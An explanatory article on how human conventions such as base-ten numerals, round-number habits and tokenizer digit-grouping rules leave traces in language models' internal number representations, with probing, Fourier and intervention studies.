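# How human notation shapes the internal representations of language models

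## Tokens, vectors and how to recognise the trace of a convention

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a large body of text to predict how text continues. People wrote most of that text using conventions such as base-ten numerals, seven-day weeks, lines of a fixed width and a particular alphabet. A convention is a human choice of notation or category that could have been different while the thing described stayed the same. For example, the number of eggs in a dozen can be written as 12, XII or, in base eight, 14. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies what goes on inside such networks, have found structures that resemble these choices, including circles on which numbers or the days of the week lie in order. Such a structure is the trace of a convention if a different convention, in an otherwise identical world, would have changed it. Finding the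 structure does not show that it is a trace, because a neat pattern inside a model can have several other origins, including the method used to find it.

### From text to vectors

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, chunks of one or more characters that the model treats as single units. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbours into a new unit. *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical introduction, illustrates the method with the string abcababc. The most common pair is ab, which occurs three times, so ab becomes a unit. The most common pair is then ab followed by c, so abc also becomes a unit, leaving the three tokens abc, ab and abc in place of eight characters. In practice, developers run this procedure on a large corpus until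 the vocabulary reaches a preset size, typically 50,000 to 200,000 tokens (Barolo, *From Tokens To Agents*, 2026). They usually fix the tokenizer before they train the model. A tokenizer built from English prose will cut the same sentence differently from one built from source code.

Every token has an identification number that selects one row from a table. This row is a list of numbers, or vector, called the token's embedding. In the larger of the two models that OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes, the table has 201,088 rows of 2,880 numbers each, about 579 million numbers in all. The lookup itself does not record that 7 comes after 6, or how a word is spelled. In an example from *From Bytes to Ideas* (2025), a network has to work out from usage that "strawberry" and "strawberries" share nine letters. During training, tokens that occur in similar contexts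 end up with similar vectors, so a model can learn the order of the days of the week from sentences in which people write "Monday" near "Tuesday", without processing a calendar.

The embedding of a token is the same wherever the token occurs. The model then passes it through a stack of layers (36 of them in the larger gpt-oss model), and each layer adds two updates to the vector it receives. Leaving out some rescaling, the rule is

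h′ = h + attention(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′).

The attention step brings in information from other tokens in the passage. The MLP, a small network inside the layer, transforms the vector at each position separately. The vector at a given layer is the token's activation. Barolo's example is the word "bank", which starts with the same embedding in "river bank" and "money at the bank" but ends with very different activations. A structure can therefore be present in the embeddings and absent from later activations, or the reverse, so researchers have to specify which vectors a finding concerns.

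### Shapes, and the tools that reveal them

A vector of 2,880 numbers is a point in a space of 2,880 dimensions, and a set of such points has a shape determined by the distances between them. If the seven days of the week lay on a straight line from Monday to Sunday, Sunday would be the farthest from Monday, but on a circle it would be as close to Monday as Tuesday is. Researchers call a curve or surface on which a model arranges the values of one concept a representation manifold. Much of the field's work makes the simpler assumption that each concept corresponds to a single direction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats that assumption as a useful approximation with known exceptions.

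Nobody can picture 2,880 dimensions, so the usual first step is to find the principal components, the few directions along which the points differ most. For example, the points (0, 0), (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6) have two coordinates each, but they differ along only one direction, one step across for every two steps up. That direction is the first principal component, and there is no variation along the second. Plotting the weekdays along their first two principal components gives a flat picture in which a circle, if there is one, may be visible. However, the directions with the most variation need not be the ones the model uses. In one recent benchmark that Barez and colleagues cite, principal components did worse than most other methods at detecting concepts and at changing a model's behaviour.

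For numbers there is a second way of looking, because numbers come in a sequence. Write e(n) for the embedding of the number n, and let n run from 0 to N − 1. Fourier analysis breaks the sequence of embeddings into repeating waves and measures the strength of each:

F(ν) = (1/√N) Σ e(n) · exp(−2πiνn),

where the frequency ν is one divided by the period. Suppose that one coordinate of the embedding were 1 for even numbers and 0 for odd ones. It would repeat every two numbers, and the analysis would show a peak, or Fourier spike, at period 2. A coordinate that stored the last digit would repeat every ten numbers and produce spikes at 10, 5, 2 and two fractional periods in between. A coordinate that grew steadily with the number would have most of its strength in the longest waves and no isolated spike at 10.

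Sparse autoencoders serve when the researcher does not know in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder has a large dictionary of directions, usually several times as many as the activation has dimensions, and it learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few of them:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, with most of the z equal to zero.

Standard training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total size of the z. The activation for "Monday" in a note about a meeting might be split into a large amount of a direction that is active on names of weekdays, and a little of one for appointments and one for capital letters. People name the directions afterwards by inspecting the texts on which each is most active. One known defect of the method is that 10 to 50 per cent of the dictionary may almost never become active if the autoencoder is badly tuned. Another is that the autoencoder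 tends to break up a circle, because a circle does not fit into one direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) had to group similar directions together before the weekdays appeared as a circle.

### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train to predict a property from a vector. To find out whether embeddings contain the last digit of a number, one can fit a linear probe on 900 of the numbers from 0 to 999 and test it on the other 100. Guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time. Because a flexible probe can memorise almost anything, Barez and colleagues also recommend a control task, in which one trains the same probe on randomly assigned labels and subtracts its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real ones. If a probe scores 90 per cent on last digits and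 85 per cent on random labels, the 5-point difference is little evidence that the embeddings contain the last digit.

Even a perfectly accurate probe does not show whether the model uses the information it recovers. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of a tiny network that takes three numbers, i, j and k, computes three intermediate values, i + j, i + j + k, and k, and outputs the second. A probe on the first value recovers i + j without error, yet that value has no effect on the output. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, described this gap between correlation and use as a main limitation of probing, and it persists in large models. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) studied truthful and deceptive answers by breaking activations into sparse-autoencoder features. Many features with large weights in the probe contributed to its readout but did not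 drive the model's behaviour, although a subset consistently affected both.

To test whether a model uses part of an activation, researchers change that part while the model runs. In patching, they replace it with the corresponding part from another run. For the input 1, 1, 1, the tiny network's intermediate values are 2, 3 and 1. Copying the first of these into the run on 2, 3, 4 leaves the output at 9, while copying the middle one changes the output to 3. Steering instead adds a direction v to the activation h, giving h + αv, where α sets the strength. The direction is often the average activation for one kind of text minus the average for another. If v is the activation for "Tuesday" minus the activation for "Monday", adding it while a model completes "The day after Monday is" should move the answer from Tuesday towards Wednesday, provided the model uses that direction to compute the answer.

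These tests provide stronger evidence than a probe. A clear and specific change in the output shows causal influence, but the absence of a change is harder to interpret, since a large network may hold the same information in several places and a backup route can compensate for the one the experimenter disturbed. Interventions can also produce the expected answer through an unrelated pathway, so a careful study checks what else the change disrupts.

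### Where a structure can come from

A structure in a model's vectors can come from at least seven sources: the world, the notation, how often people write certain things, the tokenizer, the training task, the network's architecture, and the researcher's own labels.

Vectors that order numbers by size would not be a trace of base ten, because seven stones are more than six in every numeral system. The seven-day week, however, is pure convention. A day is one turn of the Earth, but no astronomical cycle lasts seven days, and road traffic follows a weekly rhythm only because people keep the week. Months are partly conventional, since people decided their names, number and unequal lengths, but the year they divide has real seasons. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) took word statistics from Wikipedia and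 deleted all the counts of one month's name appearing near another's. The word vectors they computed from the rest still placed the months in a circle, because words like "ski" and "beach" appear near some months more than others. This does not show that the circle comes entirely from nature, since the names of holidays are also tied to particular seasons, and holidays are conventions.

How often people write something is distinct from the notation they write it in. For example, 50 is a round number in base ten, but it is common because people tend to round. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found Fourier spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in counts of how often each number occurs in a corpus, with no model involved. A spike in a model's embeddings may therefore reflect only how often numbers occur, rather than anything useful for arithmetic.

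The tokenizer adds its own divisions. The tokenizer for Llama 3, a family of models from Meta, gives every integer from 0 to 999 a single token and splits larger numbers into several. Another tokenizer could put that boundary elsewhere. The training task also matters. When Fu and colleagues trained networks only on long addition problems, periodic number vectors appeared even though the networks had no ordinary prose to learn from.

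A network's architecture can produce apparent findings before any training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging study in which a standard statistical analysis showed signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper describes a similar result for BERT, an older language model from Google, with random weights. A simple probe on the network's activations for 300 film reviews predicted better than chance whether a review was positive. The probe probably worked because even an untrained network turns different words into different vectors, and the words of a review indicate whether it is positive.

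The researcher's own labels can also impose a convention. Someone who expects a circle can train a probe to map the weekdays onto one. But a linear map with an offset can send seven points in general position, in a space of six or more dimensions, to any seven targets. With 2,880 dimensions and one vector per weekday, such a probe will produce a perfect circle whether the labels put the days in calendar or alphabetical order. Engels and colleagues guarded against this by reducing the activations to five principal components before fitting their probe. The circle is better evidence when the method that finds it was not given the order of the days.

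### Four questions for every case

To test whether a structure is present, researchers can use probes on held-out examples together with principal component or Fourier analysis. The result is convincing only if the same procedure fails on shuffled labels and on an untrained copy of the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests comparing the model with partly trained versions, which can show whether the structure is specific to the finished model.

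The most direct way to test what produced a trace is to retrain the model with one ingredient altered. Fu and colleagues did this with models of 300 million parameters (the values adjusted during training), each trained on 10 billion tokens. In one version, they replaced the numbers in each passage with those from another, which kept the sequences of numbers intact but broke their connection with the surrounding words. Barez and colleagues consider such controlled changes to training data the strongest evidence of origin, but say they are rare at realistic scale because they are expensive. They cite one exception, a study that trained three models of 6.9 billion parameters on differently filtered text. A cheaper approach, used by Karkada and colleagues, is to calculate from word counts what shape the vectors should have and compare the prediction with a finished model. A close match makes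 the counts a likely source, but doesn't rule out another cause that would produce the same shape.

Only an intervention, such as steering or patching, can settle whether a model uses a structure. A model can contain a structure and still do badly at a related task. GPT-2, a model from 2019, represents the weekdays in a circle but gets only 8 of 49 simple weekday sums right.

*Would it change if the convention changed?* This differs from asking what produced the structure. A model may learn the order of numbers by size entirely from human text, yet that order would survive a switch to base eight. The answer differs among the three illustrations. If the week had ten days, a trace of it should have ten points. If the year had thirteen months, the seasons should still make the months form a loop, but with thirteen points. The decisive experiment keeps the task and changes the notation. Fu and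 colleagues trained networks on addition in base 15, and a probe could recover the remainders for division by 3, 5 and 15, instead of the 2, 5 and 10 found with base ten.

A result like that shows that a model's representations depend on the convention, but not how, because changing the base also changes which numbers are round and where a tokenizer splits them. For most conventions, nobody has trained the alternative model, so researchers have to rely on existing variation between languages, scripts and calendars. In those comparisons, the writers and their subjects differ as well as the notation.

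## Base-ten numerals

Base ten is the most common numeral system in the world, followed by base twenty. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) points out that scholars usually trace this to counting on fingers and toes rather than to anything in arithmetic. Researchers have found traces of base ten in many language models, including circles on which the ten digits lie in order, although a model could represent a number's size without reference to ten.

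### A circle for each digit

Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, found that when models add numbers incorrectly, they are more likely to get a tens or hundreds digit wrong than to narrowly miss the total. For 132 + 238 + 324 + 139, which is 833, wrong answers such as 633 or 823 were more likely than 831 or 834. A model that stored the numbers as amounts and added them with a little noise should produce near misses instead. Levy and Geva gave 5,000 sums of seven numbers to Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, and most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model from 2024, made the same kind of error on longer sums. They also asked Llama 3 8B which of two numbers was larger when the two differed in a single digit. It was right 94 per cent of the time when the units differed,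 97 per cent for the tens and 92 per cent for the hundreds. A model that compared amounts should find 121 and 921 much easier to tell apart than 121 and 122.

To look for the digits directly, Levy and Geva trained probes whose target was a point on a circle. For a digit t in base b, the point is

circle(t) = (cos(2πt/b), sin(2πt/b)).

In base ten, the digits sit 36 degrees apart around a circle, with 9 next to 0. For each position in the numeral, a linear map turns the model's activation into two coordinates, and the angle of the resulting point gives the digit. Levy and Geva fitted these maps on 1,800 of the numbers up to 2,000 and tested them on the other 200, counting a number as correct only if every digit was right. They repeated the procedure for other bases and for another model, Mistral 7B. The table gives some of their accuracies, averaged over all layers from the third on.

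| Base | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| 8 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| 12 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 2000 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Getting every digit right is harder in a small base because numbers have more digits. For example, 2,000 has eleven digits in base two but four in base ten. Number length does not fully explain the success of base ten, because 2,000 also has four digits in base twelve, where the probes nearly always failed. The researchers used the same procedure for every base, so their labels cannot explain it either. The good result for base five may be a by-product of a decimal code, since the last two decimal digits of a number determine its last two digits in base five. The same is true of the last three or four digits.

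A digit-by-digit code is surprising in Llama 3, which has a single token for every number below 1,000 and so has to learn the digits from the way people use numbers. It is less surprising in Mistral, whose tokenizer gives each digit its own token. The probes also worked to some extent on English number words, which are themselves largely decimal. Levy and Geva applied them without retraining to the words from "zero" to "fifty", and at the best layer they were right 68.6 per cent of the time.

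To test whether Llama uses the circles, Levy and Geva gave it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and reversed the signs of both coordinates of one digit's circle at layer 3. This moves the digit to the opposite side, five steps away, so changing the tens digit should turn the answer from 375 into 325. The model gave exactly the intended answer in 10 per cent of cases for the tens and 15 per cent for the units and the hundreds. The rates were 47 to 50 per cent when small misses were also accepted. A comparable change along a straight line succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time.

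The circles therefore affect the answer without controlling it. Levy and Geva allow that the model may also hold the number in other forms. They multiplied the reversed component by 19, about the largest factor at which the model still replied with a number. Pushing an activation so far from its normal range may make the model answer wrongly for reasons unrelated to digits.

Other papers have found decimal structure with different methods. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) describes clusters of digits arranged in a circle, which become clearer in deeper layers. In *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, Cacioli (2026) measured the distances between representations of numbers in six models. Numbers on opposite sides of 10 were further apart than their sizes predicted. The effect was stronger at 100, and there was little or no such effect at 15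 or 150. If the extra distance depends on the length of the numeral, the effect at 10 should move to twelve in base twelve, where twelve is the first two-digit numeral.

### Periods of 2, 5 and 10

These circles are closely related to the repeating waves that Fourier analysis detects, since a point that goes round a circle once every ten numbers traces a wave of period 10 in each coordinate. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, first reported strong waves of periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of many pretrained models. To work out what such waves could do in a sum, they trained GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, further on additions until it got 99.74 per cent of unseen ones right, and then measured how each layer changed the scores of the possible answers.

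For 15 + 93, some components raised the scores of all numbers near 108. Others raised the scores of every even number, or of every number ending in 8. Together these identify 108, the only number between 103 and 112 that ends in 8. The last digit is also easy to compute separately, because 5 + 3 = 8 whatever the tens are. The MLPs mainly supplied the approximate size, and the attention layers mainly supplied the remainders. Zhou and colleagues filtered out the slow or the fast waves and showed that accurate addition needed both. When they trained the same network on addition from scratch, it did not develop the fast waves and was less accurate. Giving it the pretrained model's embeddings raised its test accuracy to 100 per cent, so pretraining on ordinary text had supplied something that helped with arithmetic.

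The number 37 leaves remainders of 1, 2 and 7 when divided by 2, 5 and 10. On the period-10 circle, where each unit is a step of 36 degrees, 37 sits at 252 degrees, the same position as 47. In base twelve, 37 is written 31 (three twelves and one), so it would share its last digit with 25 (written 21) and 49 (written 41), but not with 47 (three twelves and eleven). Thirty-seven stones are no more like 47 stones than like 49, so the shared position of 37 and 47 on the circle comes from the notation, or from habits that go with it.

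Periods 5 and 10 are better evidence of base ten than period 2, which tracks whether a number is odd or even. That property doesn't depend on how the number is written, and the last digit would also show it in base twelve.

Levy and Geva could read a number's digits, but they could not read the whole number from a single circle. With 2,000 numbers on one circle, neighbours are only 0.18 degrees apart. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, read whole numbers with a probe that uses many waves at once. It compares an embedding with the values of a fixed set of sine and cosine waves at each integer from 0 to 999, and picks the integer that fits best. On numbers left out of its training, the probe was nearly always right for most models in the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families. It scored zero on random vectors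 and on shuffled embeddings. A straight-line probe and one using binary digits did worse than the wave probe.

This is strong evidence of a wave-like code, but the probe's fixed waves are not multiples of ten, so its success alone does not identify the base. OLMo 2 32B was an exception. It showed little of the pattern and the probe did poorly on it, yet it got only 0.05 per cent of additions and 0.37 per cent of subtractions wrong. A model can therefore add and subtract accurately without embeddings of this form.

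In Llama 3 1B, the probe misread the numbers 0, 4, 977 and 999. When Kadlčík and colleagues adjusted the embeddings of these four numbers to fit the general pattern, the model's error rate fell from 17.6 to 13.0 per cent on additions involving them and from 8.5 to 7.7 per cent on multiplications. They acknowledge that a test of four numbers is small, but the lower error rates suggest that the model benefits from the waves.

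In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) then measured how similar the pattern is between models. They ranked the frequencies in eight models' number embeddings by strength, and the 63 strongest were the same in all eight. They chose 63 because it was the largest count with perfect agreement, which makes the result look somewhat stronger, but the models agreed much less on random sets of other tokens. Probes fitted at one layer of a model also worked at most of its other layers. All the models were trained mainly on English. Chinese and Japanese number words group by ten thousands instead of thousands, and Štefánik and colleagues leave open whether models trained mainly on those languages would differ. The waves also appear during calculation. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20 in a Llama model's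 activations as it added, and reports that the model reuses this decimal addition for cyclic concepts such as months.

### Why a spike does not guarantee a readable digit

Fu and colleagues found the same spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in Transformers (the standard architecture of attention and MLP layers) from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, and in models with other architectures, such as Mamba and xLSTM. They also found them in GloVe and FastText, which are older methods for computing word vectors, not language models.

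The spikes in bare counts of numbers, mentioned earlier, are a warning, since nobody could tell from a number's count whether it ends in 7 or 8. Fu and colleagues therefore separate two properties. One is the spike, and the other is whether a linear probe can read the remainder from an embedding. They score the probe with Cohen's kappa, which removes the effect of guessing:

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T).

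A κ of 0 means accuracy is at chance, and a κ of 100 per cent means it is perfect. For last digits, where T is 10, a κ of 85 per cent corresponds to an accuracy of about 87 per cent.

Among several networks trained on the same text, a Transformer reached a κ of 96 for division by 2 and 85 for division by 10. Gated DeltaNet, a recent design that carries a running memory through the text, reached 95 and 78. An LSTM, an older design that also has a running memory, stayed at chance for every divisor, although its spike at period 10 was larger than the Transformer's.

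The explanation is that a spike concerns averages, while a probe has to classify one number at a time. Sort the N numbers into T groups by remainder, so that for T = 10 one group contains 7, 17, 27, 37 and so on. Let μᵣ be the average embedding of group r and μ the average of all embeddings. Two matrices then describe the spread between the groups and the spread within them:

S_B = (1/T) Σᵣ (μᵣ − μ)(μᵣ − μ)ᵀ

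S_W = (1/N) Σᵣ Σₙ (e(n) − μᵣ)(e(n) − μᵣ)ᵀ, where n runs over the numbers in group r.

Let Φ_T be the total strength of the waves that repeat every T numbers, that is, ‖F(1/T)‖² + ‖F(2/T)‖² + … + ‖F((T−1)/T)‖². Fu and colleagues prove that

trace(S_B) = Φ_T / N.

The strength of the spike therefore determines how far apart the group averages are, but not how widely the members of each group are spread around their average.

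Their Theorem 1 shows that some strength at period T is necessary for a linear probe to read remainders, but no amount is sufficient. If Φ_T is zero, the averages coincide and the probe can do no better than chance. However large Φ_T is, there are embeddings for which no linear classifier beats chance by more than ε, for any ε above zero.

The proof uses embeddings with a single coordinate. For period 10, the rule is

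e(n) = A × (last digit of n) + B × (number of complete tens in n).

With A = 5 and B = 0.03, the number 37 goes to 35.09 and 47 to 35.12, while 38 goes to 40.09. All numbers ending in 7 lie between 35 and 38, with no other numbers among them, and a classifier can separate all ten final digits by cutting the line in nine places. With B = 31 instead, 37 goes to 128 and 47 to 159, and many numbers with other final digits fall between them, such as 38 at 133 and 42 at 134. A linear classifier with nine cuts now gets barely more than one number in ten right. Yet Φ₁₀ is the same in both cases, because it depends only on A.

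Real embeddings have many coordinates, so a probe can look for the direction v in which the groups are best separated. A standard measure of that separation is

J = the largest value, over all directions v, of (vᵀ S_B v) / (vᵀ S_W v).

Write s_max and s_min for the largest and smallest variance within groups in any direction. Then

Φ_T / (N (T − 1) s_max) ≤ J ≤ Φ_T / (N s_min).

The upper limit is (T − 1) × s_max/s_min times the lower one. In the LSTM, s_max/s_min was 8,569, so for last digits the upper limit is about 77,000 times the lower. The height of the spike therefore gives little information about where J lies between them. The LSTM's J was about a hundredth of the Transformer's.

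Cutting the LSTM from twelve layers to four made no difference, but adding residual connections did. With these connections, each layer added its result to its input, as in a Transformer, instead of replacing the input. The ratio s_max/s_min fell to 1,048, and κ rose from chance to 85 for division by 2 and to 39 for division by 10. The text and numerals were the same throughout.

This weakens any argument based only on spikes, including part of the 2024 evidence. It does not affect the filtering experiments of Zhou and colleagues, or the probes of Levy and Geva and of Kadlčík and colleagues, which were tested on numbers they were not trained on.

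### What the model learns the digits from

Fu and colleagues next altered the training data while keeping the Transformer and the numerals the same. In some versions they restricted attention so that only a few numbers could influence one another, in some they cut the text into short windows, and in others they changed the numbers. The table shows κ for the last digit.

| Training data | κ (%) |
|---|---|
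| Original text | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers able to interact | 77.2 |
| Windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most two numbers able to interact | 53.0 |
| Windows of 8 tokens | 51.7 |
| Windows of 4 tokens | 47.4 |
| No two numbers able to interact | 45.0 |
| Windows of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Sequences of numbers moved to other passages | 28.8 |
| Every number replaced by a random draw | about 0 |

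The spikes at 2, 5 and 10 remained in every version. In the last version, each number occurred as often as before but in random places. The model could therefore learn only how common each number was, which was enough for the spikes but not for the digits.

The digits seem to depend on at least two signals, the words around a number and the other numbers near it. When the model could not relate any number to another, it still scored 45.0 from the surrounding words. When numbers kept their order but lost their proper surroundings, it scored 28.8. Both scores are well below the original 85.4. Prices that end in 99 and lists that count upwards could carry such information. Word2vec and PPMI, two older methods that compute word vectors from co-occurrence, scored 29.3 and 27.1 on the unaltered text.

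The training procedure also affects κ. Fu and colleagues compared two optimizers, Muon and AdamW, which are rules for adjusting a network's parameters. The Transformer's κ for the last digit was 85.4 with Muon and 72.1 with AdamW. For Mamba-2, another design with a running memory, it was 76.7 with Muon and 80.1 with AdamW. The spikes were nearly identical in all four cases.

The effect of base ten is clearest in which remainders a linear probe can read. With the original text, κ was 96.1 for division by 2, 85.4 for 10, 63.5 for 5 and 34.9 for 4, and it was near chance for 3, 7 and 9. The score for 5 is lower than the score for 10, even though the last digit determines both remainders. A likely reason is that digits with the same remainder for 5, such as 2 and 7, sit opposite each other on the period-10 circle, so a linear probe cannot group them using that circle and needs a separate wave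 of period 5.

Larger models are less limited to this pattern. Fu and colleagues ran the probe on eight pretrained models, and all had nearly perfect scores for division by 2, 5 and 10. GPT-2 was at chance for 3, 7 and 9, but DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, reached 98.8, 84.4 and 92.0. A number's remainder after division by 7 is the same in every notation, and the last decimal digit gives no information about it. Base ten therefore seems to make some remainders easier to learn without preventing models from learning others. Llama 3 8B scored 99.8 for division by 3, although Levy and Geva's probes for base three almost always failed on it. The results are compatible because the remainder is only the last base-three digit, and a number near 2,000 has seven digits in base three.

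Fu and colleagues also tested whether the difference between spikes and readable digits matters in practice. They trained two of their models further on six-digit and nine-digit addition, and the model trained on the original text learned much faster than the one trained on text with randomly drawn numbers. But drawing the numbers at random also removed everything else the text conveyed about them, so readable digits may not fully explain the faster learning.

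### Round numbers

The frequencies of numbers, which may be all that the spikes require, probably repeat every ten because people prefer round numbers. *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English* (Woodin, Winter and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 1.7 million numbers in the British National Corpus. According to *Numeral Frequency and Roundness*, a summary of that study, small numbers and round numbers are more common, and several kinds of roundness each add to a number's frequency. A measure of roundness in tens had the strongest effect, and being a multiple of 5 had the weakest. Roundness also mattered more in informational writing than in fiction and conversation.

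A simple case shows how this produces spikes. Suppose every number from 0 to 999 occurs equally often, except that each multiple of 10 occurs h extra times. The Fourier spectrum of the counts then has spikes of height 100h/√1000, or about 3.2h, at periods 10, 5, 3⅓, 2½ and 2, and nothing at any other period. The counts differ between 40 and its neighbours but not between 37 and 38. The LSTM's spectrum closely resembles that of the real counts, and Fu and colleagues conclude that its number embeddings capture little beyond how common each number is.

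Which numbers are round depends on the base, as Cacioli notes, citing earlier work on human number use. In base twelve, the numerals 30 and 100 stand for 36 and 144. If people who counted in twelves rounded as people do now, the frequencies would have spikes at periods such as 12, 6, 4 and 3. So a spike at period 10 can result from base ten even in a model with no usable information about digits.

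### Addition in bases ten, fifteen and sixteen

Fu and colleagues also changed the base itself, training Transformers from scratch to add numbers of up to six digits. As mentioned earlier, the remainders that probes could read changed from those for 2, 5 and 10 in base 10 to those for 3, 5 and 15 in base 15. In base 16 the probes stayed at chance, and the Fourier peaks fell at arbitrary periods. (Whether such structure appears at all also depends on how the tokenizer splits the numbers.)

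The explanation relies on the Chinese remainder theorem. If p and q have no common factor, a number's remainders on division by p and by q together determine its remainder on division by p × q. For base ten, p and q are 2 and 5. The digit 7 leaves remainders of 1 and 2, written (1, 2), and the digit 8 gives (0, 3). Adding the pairs gives (1, 5), which becomes (1, 0) because 5 is divisible by 5. The only odd digit divisible by 5 is 5, which is the last digit of 7 + 8 = 15. A network can therefore split the addition of last digits into two smaller problems, one for each remainder. Base 15 splits in the same way into 3 and 5.

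Unlike ten, sixteen (2 × 2 × 2 × 2) cannot be split into smaller factors that have no prime in common. A number's remainders when divided by 2, 4 and 8 therefore do not determine its remainder when divided by 16. The digits 3 and 11, for example, both leave remainders of 1, 3 and 3. According to Fu and colleagues, training therefore puts too little pressure on the network to learn the smaller remainders.

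This explains the periods in bases 10 and 15 better than it explains their absence in base 16. Fu and colleagues cite earlier networks that learned addition modulo 113 and arranged numbers on circles, even though 113 is prime and so has no split either. They point out that the remainder was an explicit part of that task, which may be the relevant difference, but the lack of a split is not enough by itself to keep a network from using circles.

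Fu and colleagues trained these models on addition alone, not on text in another base, so the training data contained no prices, dates or preference for round numbers. The experiment shows that training a network to calculate in a base can give it that base's periods, but a language model would also learn from the ways people use numbers in that base. Rewriting every numeral of an existing corpus in base twelve would be a closer but still imperfect test. The people who wrote the corpus rounded in tens, so 50 would still be common, written as 42, and spikes that come from rounding should stay where they are. If the tokenizer gave each small number a single token, as Llama 3's does, the rewriting would merely rename those tokens, and the new notation would change the model's input only in numbers long enough for the tokenizer to split.

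## How tokenizers split numbers

When a tokenizer gives every number below 1,000 its own token, the model doesn't receive the digits of those numbers separately. The tokenizer has to split longer numbers into several tokens, and engineers decide where to split them. Their choice affects which sums a model gets wrong. In networks trained only on addition, it can also determine whether the internal representations of numbers have periods of 2, 5 and 10.

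### Where the cuts fall

Without a special rule, byte-pair encoding treats digits like letters. As a result, GPT-3 splits numbers irregularly, and a number such as 710 may have its own token while 711 does not (Singh and Strouse, 2024, *Tokenization counts*). Most later tokenizers apply a fixed rule to digits before any merging. *Integer tokenization is now much less insane* (2024) describes the two rules common at the time: one token per digit, and groups of three digits counted from the left. Groups counted from the right are rarer, but a recent family of open models uses them (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026, *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*).

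| Rule | Tokens for 1234567 | Models |
|---|---|---|
| One digit per token | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | PaLM, Llama 1 and 2, Mistral, Gemma 3 |
| Groups of three from the left | 123, 456, 7 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Llama 3 |
| Groups of three from the right | 1, 234, 567 | Arcee Trinity |

Whether a tokenizer splits 1234567 into 123|456|7 or 1|234|567 matters because a digit's value depends on its distance from the right-hand end of the number. When the tokenizer groups digits from the left, the token 123 stands for 123,000 in 123456, for 1,230,000 in 1234567 and for 12,300,000 in 12345678. When it groups them from the right, every group is a number of units, thousands or millions. The same rules apply to years, so 1984 becomes 198|4 or 1|984. Splitting 1234567 into single digits avoids uneven groups but produces seven tokens instead of three.

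Cutting numbers into groups of three digits from the right matches how people write long numbers with separators. *Right to Left Integer Tokenization* (2024) points out that this turns 1000 into 1|000, which looks like 1,000, while cutting from the left gives 100|0. Chetverina (2026), in *A Triadic Suffix Tokenization Scheme for Numerical Reasoning*, mentions other conventions, a 3-2-2 pattern in India and groups of four in China, which would turn 1234567 into 12,34,567 and 123,4567. The groups of three in OpenAI's tokenizers may not come from the commas. Singh and Strouse suspect that the purpose was compression, since longer tokens fit more numerical text into the same number of tokens.

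### Adding with groups out of step

In 2024, Singh and Strouse tested how the direction of digit grouping affects addition in OpenAI's models, without retraining them. The tokenizer of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 never joins a digit to a comma, so writing 8302080 as 8,302,080 makes it group the digits from the right. The models added random numbers of seven to nine digits, with eight worked examples before each problem. With commas, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.6 to 97.8 per cent, and GPT-4's from 84.4 to 98.9 per cent.

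In the controls, unusual separators, as in 8#302#080, worked about as well as commas, so the commas' familiarity in print probably does not explain why they helped. Extra spaces did not help, and neither did separators that kept the groups counted from the left, so the additional computation that extra tokens give the model per sum is also unlikely to explain it.

Most of the errors occurred when the answer was longer than either of the numbers added. GPT-3.5 got only 8.25 per cent of these sums right when the numbers were written without commas, and in nearly all its wrong answers the first three digits were right and the fourth was wrong. The sum 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536 suggests a reason. Split from the left, the numbers become 830|208|0 and 352|945|6, and the answer becomes 118|315|36. The leading groups, 830 and 352, add up to 1183 with the carry, but the first token of the answer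 holds only three digits, so the final 3 goes at the front of the next token, with digits from another part of the sum. Split from the right, 8|302|080 and 3|529|456 give 11|831|536, and each token of the answer depends only on the two tokens in the same place and a carry.

GPT-3.5 could also regroup the digits itself. When the worked examples led it to copy the problem with commas before answering, it did nearly as well as when the problem already had commas. The direction of grouping mattered less in the June 2023 version of GPT-4, but mattered more again in GPT-4 Turbo. Singh and Strouse presume GPT-4 Turbo is the smaller model, so larger size may partly compensate for the tokenizer.

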